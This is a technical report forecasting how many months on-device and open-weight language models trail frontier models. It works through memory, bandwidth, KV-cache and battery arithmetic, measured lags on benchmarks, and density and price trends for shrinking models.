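# Forecasting when on-device AI will match frontier models, and the milestones that would confirm or refute the forecast

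## What it means for a device to match the frontier, and what limits a device

On-device AI means running an AI model on hardware the user owns, such as a phone or laptop, instead of on a company's servers. Most of these models are language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the learned numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up the model. On-device models are weaker than frontier models, which are the most capable models publicly available at a given date and run in data centres. But on-device models improve quickly and later reach test scores that once required a data centre. The lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and an on-device model matching it. Forecasting on-device AI mostly means estimating this lag and judging whether it will stay the same.

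Product planners need that estimate to choose between building on a cloud model now and waiting for a local one. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, a summary of work by the researchers Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi, gives four reasons to wait: a local model answers without a network delay, works offline, keeps private data on the device and costs the developer nothing to serve. Companies that sell access to frontier models worry that the lag will be short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that a short lag makes it hard to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability.

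The lag between frontier and on-device models also matters to regulators, because many safeguards on powerful AI work at the server, where the provider can refuse a request, log it, close an account or withdraw the model. These controls don't work on a copy already on someone's laptop. Assuming that somebody releases the weights, the lag is roughly how long regulators can rely on such controls for any given capability.

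### Fixed and moving targets

A phone could match the frontier by equaling either the best model from a named past date, which is a fixed target, or the best model available at the time of comparison, which is a moving target.

Ahmad Osman made a forecast of the fixed kind in a talk that AI Engineer, a conference series, wrote up in 2026. He predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory, would run something as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models at the time of the talk. He expects a future, more efficient model to match GLM 5.2, but does not expect GLM 5.2's own weights to fit on the card.

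An example shows how far apart the two kinds of target are. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on this index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) appeared. The example assumes that this rate continues, that the frontier stands at 170 in January 2027, and that devices trail it by exactly 12 months. The score and the lag are round numbers chosen for illustration.

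| Date | Frontier | Device | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | 170 | 156 | 14 |
| January 2028 | 184 | 170 | 14 |
| January 2029 | 198 | 184 | 14 |

In January 2028 the device reaches 170, the frontier score of a year earlier, and a year after that it reaches 184. It matches each frontier score 12 months late and never matches the current one. The gap in points is the lag multiplied by the frontier's rate of progress, so if the frontier rises steadily, the gap is zero only when the lag is zero.

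To catch up with the frontier as it advances, devices would have to improve faster than it does. If devices gained 21 points a year and the frontier gained 14, devices would close a 14-point gap in two years. A constant lag, however short, is therefore evidence that devices are not on course to catch up.

The capability gap can also change while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning progress by only 6 points a year. A 12-month lag equals 6 points at that rate and 14 points at the frontier's recent rate.

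The fixed target is more useful for most practical decisions. An app that summarises meeting notes needs a certain level of capability, and once a model on a phone reaches it, the app's developer has little reason to care how much better data-centre models have become. The same is true for a regulator worried about one specific dangerous capability. The moving target matters more to firms that sell cloud access, because their customers pay for the advantage cloud models have over on-device ones.

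### Three tiers of device

A model can run on a gaming PC long before it can run on a phone, though both are consumer hardware, so forecasts need to separate three tiers: phones, laptops, and desktops with one gaming graphics card. The RTX 5090 is at the top of the desktop tier. Epoch AI used this card, then priced under $2,500, to compare local models with the frontier, so its estimate of the lag applies only to machines of that class. A current high-end iPhone has 12 GB of memory, compared with the card's 32 GB, and the phone's operating system and other apps need part of it. Laptops vary widely, but PrismML, a start-up that compresses models to fit small devices, considers an 18 GB model too large for most of them (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*).

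A desktop graphics card may hold a nearly lossless copy of a model that fits on a phone only in a heavily compressed, less accurate form. A claim that a model "runs" on a phone therefore needs to specify which version.

### Fitting the weights into memory

A model's weights have to fit into the device's memory, and the space they take follows from simple arithmetic:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

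Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that PrismML started from, has 27 billion parameters, so at 16 bits it needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB.

At 4 bits the formula gives 13.5 GB, but the label "4-bit" is misleading. Compressed files also hold scale factors, which convert the small stored numbers back to the right range, and they usually keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. A more accurate measure is effective bits per weight, the total stored bits divided by the number of weights. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, an account of PrismML's technical report, puts a popular "4-bit" version of this model at 5.2 effective bits, or 17.6 GB, which is 30% larger than the formula gives at 4 bits.

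PrismML's smallest version, 1-bit Bonsai 27B, stores each weight as a plus or minus sign, which takes one bit. Every group of 128 weights also shares one 16-bit scale factor, which adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight. At 1.125 bits per weight, the formula gives 3.8 GB, and PrismML lists the model at 3.9 GB.

PrismML says that a 12 GB iPhone leaves about 6 GB for an app that runs a model. Other phones may leave less. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance says that often less than 4 GB is available after the operating system takes its share. Only the 1.125-bit version fits in 6 GB, since the 16-bit version needs nine times that much memory and the nominal 4-bit version needs almost three times as much.

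With 6 GB and a conventional 5.2 bits per weight, a phone can hold about 9 billion parameters, and fewer once the model's working memory is counted. Fitting 27 billion parameters into the same space requires an average of less than 1.8 bits per weight. So a phone can gain capability in three ways: makers can add memory, developers can improve 9-billion-parameter models, or compression below 2 bits can work well enough for phones to run larger ones.

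### How fast a device can write

Fitting the model is not enough, because it also has to run at a tolerable speed. Writing an answer, one token at a time, is called decoding. For each new token the processor reads essentially all the weights out of memory and does very little arithmetic with each one. That puts a ceiling on speed:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. Apple (2026) announced in September that the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, has 50% more bandwidth than the A19 Pro, but did not give a figure. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) lists the A19 Pro at 76.8 GB per second, which would put the A20 Pro at 115.2. Dexter (2026), in *«Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь»*, a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports 115.2 GB per second, along with 12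 GB of memory. Dividing that bandwidth by the 3.9 GB size of 1-bit Bonsai 27B gives a ceiling of about 30 tokens per second. The table repeats the calculation for the other versions and for Apple's M6, a Mac chip that MacRumors lists at up to 170 GB per second.

| Version of the 27B model | Size | Ceiling, iPhone 17 Pro (A19 Pro) | Ceiling, iPhone 18 Pro (A20 Pro) | Ceiling, M6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
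| 16 bits | 54 GB | 1.4 tokens/s | 2.1 tokens/s | 3.1 tokens/s |
| 5.2 bits | 17.6 GB | 4.4 tokens/s | 6.5 tokens/s | 9.7 tokens/s |
| 1.125 bits | 3.9 GB | 20 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s | 44 tokens/s |

The first two rows are hypothetical for the phones, since those versions do not fit in memory. They still show that compressing a model to fewer bits per weight reduces the memory it needs and lets it generate text proportionally faster.

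The formula is better for ruling out speeds than for predicting them, because real speeds fall below the ceiling, sometimes far below. PrismML's model generated about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, a bit over half of what the bandwidth allows. Neurohive reports 105 tokens per second for the same model on an H100, a data-centre chip. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance puts the memory bandwidth of data-centre chips at 2,000 to 3,000 GB per second, which would allow at least 500 tokens per second, so memory bandwidth is evidently not the main constraint there.

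The iPhone 18 Pro also shows that a sensible hardware forecast can be badly wrong. Days before the launch, MacRumors reasoned that the M6 had only 10% more bandwidth than its predecessor, so the A20 Pro would probably reach about 85 GB per second. The actual increase was five times the predicted one. The memory available for models did not grow, if Dexter's report of 12 GB is right, so the new phone can run the same models faster but can't hold much larger ones.

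Speculative decoding can partly get around the ceiling. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance credits the method with speed-ups of two to three times. PrismML reports a smaller gain in decoding speed, about 35% on an H100, and leaves its draft model off by default on Apple chips because checking the guesses does not yet give a net speed-up there.

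### Reading the prompt

Before a model writes anything, it has to read the prompt, a stage called prefill. The model can process many prompt tokens at once, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the main limit.

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 54 billion for a 27-billion-parameter model. The Neural Engine, Apple's neural processing unit (NPU), is the part of the chip built for AI arithmetic, and MacRumors puts its speed in recent iPhones at about 35 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes 1.5 milliseconds, while reading 3.9 GB of weights at the A19 Pro's 76.8 GB per second takes 51 milliseconds. Decoding therefore leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle. The arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes about 3 seconds, far longer than reading the weights once. No phone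 sustains its peak rate, so actual waits will be longer.

Apple says the A20 Pro has double the AI processing power of the A19 Pro. Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026) reports that Qualcomm, which makes chips for Android phones, claims 50% faster prefill for its next generation with 4-bit weights. Gains like these shorten the wait before the first word but do much less for the speed of the words that follow, which depends mainly on bandwidth.

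### Long texts and the KV cache

A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This KV cache grows with the length of the text. In Qwen3.6-27B it takes 64 KiB per token at 16-bit precision, according to Neurohive. At the model's maximum length of about 262,000 tokens, the cache takes 17.2 GB, more than four times the size of the 1-bit weights. This design already saves memory, because only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a growing cache.

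On a phone, the weights and the cache share the same 6 GB. The weights take 3.9 GB, and the remaining 2.1 GB would hold about 32,000 tokens if nothing else used it, but the model also needs memory for temporary calculations. Neurohive gives a peak of 11.6 to 12.2 GB for 1-bit Bonsai with 100,000 tokens of text. Weights and cache account for about 10.5 GB of this, which leaves about 1.1 to 1.8 GB for other uses. If the overhead on a phone is similar, the practical limit is more like 5,000 to 15,000 tokens. PrismML also supplies a 4-bit version of the cache, which would raise that limit roughly fourfold.

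The cache also slows decoding, because the device has to read it along with the weights at every step. At 30,000 tokens, the cache adds about 2 GB to each read, which lowers the iPhone 18 Pro's maximum speed from 30 tokens per second to about 20.

### Heat, battery and the cost of long reasoning

A phone has no fan and a small battery. Triggs (2026), in *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead*, reports from several years of testing that phone processors often do well in short benchmarks but lose a substantial part of their performance after several minutes under load. A speed measured over a few seconds is therefore a poor guide to the speed of a ten-minute job. Apple redesigned the iPhone 18 Pro's cooling to address this slowdown and claims up to 40% better sustained performance than the previous model. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural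 Engine* advises waiting for independent data before relying on that claim.

Jobs of that length are common with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer. In PrismML's battery test, an iPhone 17 Pro Max produced 672 tokens for each 1% of charge. At 11 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 300-token answer would take almost 16 minutes and use about 15% of the battery. The answer alone would take 27 seconds and use less than 0.5%. Dexter reports that the model runs about twice as fast on the iPhone 18 Pro, but the reasoning and answer together would still take around 8 minutes, even if the phone held that speed throughout.

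Reasoning therefore takes more time and energy on a phone than model size alone suggests. Every extra token adds to both, and later tokens are slower than the first because the cache grows and the phone heats up. This also complicates any claim that a phone has matched a past frontier model. PrismML ran Bonsai's benchmarks on H100s with reasoning switched on. A phone with the same weights could in principle earn the same scores, but a user might have to wait a quarter of an hour for each hard question.

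A small model can also make up for its size by generating more tokens. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance notes that Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters, can beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it searches through many candidate answers. This saves memory, but not necessarily time. A model one-eighth the size that generates eight times as many tokens, one after another, moves just as much data. It is faster only if it works on several candidates in parallel, so that each reading of the weights serves them all.

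### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token. It contains many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The weights used for a token are the model's active parameters. Qualcomm says its next phone chips will run such models with up to 30 billion parameters. In its example, about 3 billion are active at a time, according to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates.

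The memory formula then uses the total parameter count, because the next token may need any expert. At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take 15 GB. The decoding speed formula uses only the active parameters, which take 1.5 GB. On a phone with 50 to 90 GB per second of memory bandwidth, the range the Edge AI and Vision Alliance gives, the model can generate at most 33 to 60 tokens per second. A conventional model of the same total size could generate at most 3 to 6.

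A mixture of experts thus eases the bandwidth limit but not the memory limit. The 15 GB in this example is two and a half times the memory an app can use on a 12 GB iPhone. If the experts do not all fit in memory, the phone has to load the missing ones from much slower storage when they are needed, and most of the speed advantage disappears. For this reason, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance considers the approach still hard on phones. The advantage also shrinks during prefill, because the many tokens in a prompt together use most of the experts, so the chip has to read nearly the whole model.

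## How many months local models have trailed the frontier

A small model's lag on a test is the time between its release and that of the first frontier model that scored at least as high. Epoch AI has published the scores and dates needed to calculate this lag for dozens of models. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, came out on July 15, 2025 and scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The first frontier model to score at least 74 was OpenAI's o1, which got 75 and which Epoch AI dates to December 5, 2024. The lag is therefore 222 days, a little over seven months.

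A forecast based on a single pair of models is unreliable, so the table below applies the same steps to five small models from Epoch AI's data. Each set a GPQA Diamond record among models that fit on the best gaming graphics card of its day.

| Small model | Released | Score | First frontier model to match it | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Medium | April 2024 | 33 | Claude 2 (35), July 2023 | 9.4 months |
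| Mistral Small 2 | September 2024 | 38 | GPT-4 Preview (42), November 2023 | 10.4 months |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 57.5 | o1-mini (60), September 2024 | 3.0 months |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | April 2025 | 68.9 | o1 (75), December 2024 | 4.8 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74 | o1 (75), December 2024 | 7.3 months |

The lags vary from 3 to 10 months, largely because the frontier moves in jumps. The release of o1 raised the best score from 62 to 75, so any small model that scores above 62 and up to 75 counts as matching o1. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus gets a lag of 4.8 months even though it scored six points lower than o1. The lag is longer if a small model has to reach 75 to match o1. No small model in Epoch AI's table had done so by August 2025, eight months after o1's release.

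### Gaming cards in 2025

To smooth out these jumps, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best small-model scores over time and another to the frontier's, then averaged the distance between the lines.

A model counted as small if its weights, at roughly 4 bits each, fitted entirely in the memory of the best Nvidia gaming card of the period, with 6.6 GiB reserved for the KV cache and 2 GiB for other overhead. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

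The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects) and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, including those two. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months. Epoch AI summarizes the lag as 6 to 12 months. Because the first three measures overlap, the evidence is closer to two independent findings than four. Local models trailed by about seven months on exam-style tests and about twelve on users' votes.

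Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to specific benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, though user votes are also an imperfect measure of capability.

On LM Arena, small models appeared to be catching up, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. In August 2023 the best small model in the table trailed GPT-4 by 130 points, and two years later the best one trailed GPT-5 by 79. If both trends continued, small models would catch up around spring 2027.

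The study budgets memory for only 8,000 tokens of text, but Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would expand the cache to about 15 GiB. A 32-billion-parameter model would then need about 33 GiB in total, and an RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB. On these generic assumptions, EXAONE would not fit on the card while working through a long problem, although a model with a smaller cache might. The study also relied on existing benchmark scores and did not test 4-bit copies on a card, so its estimate of the lag leaves out any accuracy lost in compression.

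### Extending the measurement to 2026

The data in that study stop in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, shows no later update for consumer hardware. But Epoch AI based its frontier trend on Epoch Capabilities Index scores it downloaded on September 1, 2026, and these include scores for a few models small enough for an RTX 5090.

Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, is the strongest model on the list that clearly fits the card. It scored 145.0 in April 2026. The first frontier model to reach that score was o3, in April 2025, so the lag is 11.9 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also from April 2026, scored 142.4 and trails o1, the first frontier model to reach that score, by 15.5 months.

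That estimate is rough. The 90% interval for the Qwen model's score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which would give lags of about 16 and 8 months respectively. Small differences in score can also change the lag by months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, beat o1-mini by less than 0.2 points, so under the usual rule its match is o1 and its lag is 7.6 months. If it had scored a quarter of a point lower, its match would have been o1-mini and its lag 10.7 months.

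Missing models could also bias the result. Epoch AI says its coverage of smaller models is less complete because it prioritises evaluating frontier models. The September scores omit Qwen3.6-27B, the model that PrismML compressed for phones. If an untested small model was better than Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, the true lag was shorter. It is too early to conclude that the lag has grown since 2025, but nothing here suggests it has shrunk below six months.

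Ahmad Osman's forecast that an RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2 by late 2027 looks cautious, given a lag of about a year. GLM 5.2 scores 152.0 on the same index, a level the frontier first reached with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A 12-month lag would put the match in November 2026 and a 16-month lag in March 2027, while his date allows for a lag of about 24 months.

### Open-weight models of any size

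More recent estimates cover open-weight models in general, most of which are far too large for a consumer device. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At the 0.54 bytes per parameter that Epoch AI assumes for 4-bit models, its weights take about 594 GB, more than 18 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Even at 1.125 bits per weight, they would take 155 GB.

The lag for open-weight models is a lower bound on the lag for devices, because every downloadable model that fits on a gaming card is also an open-weight model and can at most tie with the best of them. A phone maker could in principle achieve a shorter lag with a private model, but that model would have to beat downloadable ones hundreds of times its size.

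Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available. The test was lenient: when Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the scores from resampled benchmark data, the open model had to score higher in only 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher raises the estimated lag to six months.

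The six-month figure is more useful for forecasting. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag using a different index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. The lag is therefore shortest at release, and an average over time, like Epoch AI's, will usually be longer.

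In cybersecurity, the lag is closer to half a year. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026, matched the scores frontier closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had a lag at release that was twice as long on the least favourable measure as on the most favourable. The first row of the table comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, and the next two come from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The last row applies the usual rule to Epoch AI's scores.

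| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |

Open models probably trail by more than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for the same reason. It adds that leading closed labs don't always release their best models, and all these comparisons omit the unreleased ones.

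The same index also gives an idea of how much the lower bound leaves out. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of any size in April 2026, scored 151.0 and was 5.0 months behind the frontier. The same rule puts Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B 11.9 months behind, so fitting on one gaming card added about seven months to the lag. Models on laptops and phones have less memory to use and presumably trail by more. The phone tests covered later give some evidence of how much more.

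### Is the open-weight lag shrinking?

The measured lag depends on the test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cybersecurity lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from the three months it reported in October 2025 to four.

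The sources disagree more sharply about the turn of 2025. The online tracker shows the gap peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while the LessWrong analysis finds it was smallest around DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Both could be right, because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not. But a trend line that starts at V3 slopes down much more steeply than one that starts a month later.

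Doubleword's half-joking blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the open-weight lag on one benchmark and extended it until the lag reached zero, on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that same date. Doubleword also warned in the post that one benchmark was not enough and repeated the exercise on 18.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by how long a task they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation deserves little weight, given how Doubleword's similar one turned out and how much the measured trend varies between tests. The same goes for the LM Arena trends that meet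 in spring 2027.

### From GPT-4o to a phone in 23 months

A popular estimate from spring 2026 is that phone models trail the frontier by 23 months, the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and Google's release of Gemma 4 E4B, a free model for phones, in April 2026. According to the same estimate, the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's performance fell 450-fold over that time, from 1.8 trillion to 4 billion.

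The 450-fold figure is poorly supported because OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size. The 1.8 trillion parameter count is an unconfirmed figure usually given for the original GPT-4 of 2023. Epoch AI's table lists it for that model and gives no figure for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, the reduction would be 50-fold. The 23-month figure doesn't depend on the parameter count, so it needs a separate check.

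They depend mainly on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. GPT-4o already solved about 90% of them, which makes the test nearly saturated: most of the models worth comparing score close to the maximum. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index helps explain why this is a problem. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it as a form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who took different exams. In simplified form:

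**expected score = σ(steepness × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Going from 90% to 97% takes about four and a half times as much added capability as going from 50% to 57%. Near the top of a test, a small model can therefore score within a few points of a frontier model that is much better at harder work.

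Other tests give very different lags behind GPT-4o. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has about the same nominal size as Gemma 4 E4B, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, against GPT-4o's 49. That would put the lag at 15 months at most. But on MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan 4B scored 52 against GPT-4o's 74, so by that measure it had not caught up. The 23-month figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on short coding problems, but weak evidence about a phone's lag in general.

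By the same estimate, laptops trail the frontier by three to four months. That is close to the lag for open-weight models of any size, including those too large for a laptop. It is also shorter than every average lag Epoch AI found for an RTX 5090.

### Comparing scores from different dates

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is shorter than the span of many forecasts, so forecasters have to keep changing tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, handles this by dividing the history of open models into eras and judging the models in each by the benchmarks that mattered then. The other common solution is to combine many tests into one index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the one Epoch AI uses.

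But an index can change over time. Raschka avoided the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because its component tests differ between versions, and instead used the company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale. Epoch AI's scores also shift when it adds results or refits its statistical model. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the Epoch AI data from late May 2026 and 161.7 in September, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6. Each change equals about two months of frontier progress, so comparing a small model's score from one table with a frontier score from the other could make the lag wrong by that much.

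Scores shift more over longer periods. In October 2025, Epoch AI described the open-weight gap of about 7 points as similar to the distance from o3 to GPT-5. In the September 2026 scores, those two models are 2.9 points apart. The apparent growth of the gap from 7 points to 8 is therefore unreliable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists another change on November 4, 2026, when the index moved to a Bayesian model. A lag measured after that date needs both scores from the new version.

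Even within one version, the gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions. When Gemma 2 27B came out in June 2024, it was 7.6 points below the frontier and 15.4 months behind it. In April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was 13.5 points below and 11.9 months behind. The lag shrank while the gap grew because the frontier had started improving more than twice as fast.

Forecasts in points are also uncertain because the frontier's future score is uncertain. Epoch AI's trend, extended to December 3, 2026, gives a score of about 169 for the next frontier model, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. At the current rate, that range covers more than eight months of progress.

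## Whether small models keep gaining in reasoning and in knowledge

Devices keep matching the scores of earlier frontier models because developers keep improving models without adding parameters. Phones depend on this more than desktops do because they have less memory. So far, small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests but barely at all in how many obscure facts they can recall, so reasoning and knowledge need separate forecasts.

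### The densing law

The idea that models steadily shrink at a given level of ability comes largely from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They defined a ratio called capability density:

**capability density = size a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual size**

Turning a score into an equivalent size takes two curves. For the first, the researchers trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer:

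**loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)**

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four values come from the fit. Models this small score near chance on real benchmarks, so the researchers used larger, fully trained models for the second curve, which maps loss to score. To find a model's equivalent size, they read both curves backwards, from score to loss and then from loss to N, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

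A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the later Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training data.

The sample was 29 open base models, meaning models that developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. The five benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs). The researchers fitted a line to the highest density reached by each date:

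**ln(maximum density) = A × t + B**

With t in days, A is about 0.007, so density doubles every 99 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.007), or 3.3 months. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At either rate, the model size needed for a given score falls 11- or 12-fold a year.

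Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers over-optimise for well-known tests. The method can magnify this problem, because on a nearly saturated test it converts a few extra points into a large increase in equivalent size. The team also develops the MiniCPM models, one of which is among the densest in the sample. The doubling time reasonably summarises progress on five older tests, but it is much less certain to hold in general.

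Developers also can't get the gain just by shrinking a large model. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with smaller versions made by pruning (removing parts of the network) or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after shrinking.

### From a trillion parameters to eight billion

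The law can be used to estimate when an 8-billion-parameter model will match one with a trillion. The smaller model has 1/125 as many parameters, so density has to double about seven times (2⁷ = 128). That takes 23 months at 3.3 months per doubling, or 24 months at 3.5. Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, came out in April 2026, so an 8-billion-parameter model would match it in spring 2028. A 27-billion-parameter model, which fits on a phone only at about one bit per weight, needs 5.2 doublings and would match it in autumn 2027.

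This estimate needs several assumptions:

- The trend continues. The data end in April 2025, three years before the predicted match. Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to last because investment is strong, which is a reason for optimism but doesn't establish a rate. If doublings took twice as long, the match would take four years.
- The trend holds for much larger models. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, and the check on the second curve used models with tens of billions.
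- The trillion-parameter model is as dense as the best models of its day. The largest models usually aren't, because developers can't afford to optimise their training fully. If its density were half the record, the match would come one doubling sooner.
- Both models do similar work per answer. The law covers base models without long reasoning, so it leaves out the cost of extra tokens.
- Gains on the five tests carry over to other tasks and don't come from test questions leaking into the training data.
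- Somebody trains and releases an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the latest methods.
- Knowledge shrinks as fast as reasoning does.

For general test scores, two years may even be an overestimate. In April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was about seven months further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model of any size. If the open models that had reached its score seven months earlier had about a trillion parameters, the law would have predicted a 16-month delay. One comparison can't establish a faster rate, but it is consistent with the suspicion that very large models are less dense than the record holders. Only the last assumption has strong evidence against it.

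### Falling prices and falling training compute

Falling prices for using a model don't by themselves show that models are shrinking, though people often cite them as if they did. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold, from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. That is faster than their density trend, and they attribute the difference to better software for running models.

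*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for newer models writing more tokens. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate technical progress, the study looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

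Prices can fall without any change in model size. A provider can accept a smaller profit or buy more efficient chips, but neither makes the model fit on a phone. A mixture-of-experts model also costs less to run than a dense model of the same total size, but it needs as much memory.

The other trend is the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, which Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated at about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Estimates for more recent years that include later stages of training are several times higher, but they vary widely depending on which models are chosen.

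A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama-1 used 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 used 15 trillion, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on the larger amount would take almost 11 times as much compute as training it on the smaller. Using more training compute is one of the main ways developers improve small models.

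The table shows how much a forecast changes if someone treats one of these rates as the rate at which models shrink.

| What falls, at a fixed level of capability | Fall per year | Time for a 125-fold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (Xiao and colleagues) | 11 to 12 times | about 2 years |
| Price of running a benchmark (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times | 2.1 to 3 years |
| The same price, technical progress only (Gundlach and colleagues) | about 3 times | 4.4 years |
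| Training compute, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | about 3 times | 4.4 years |

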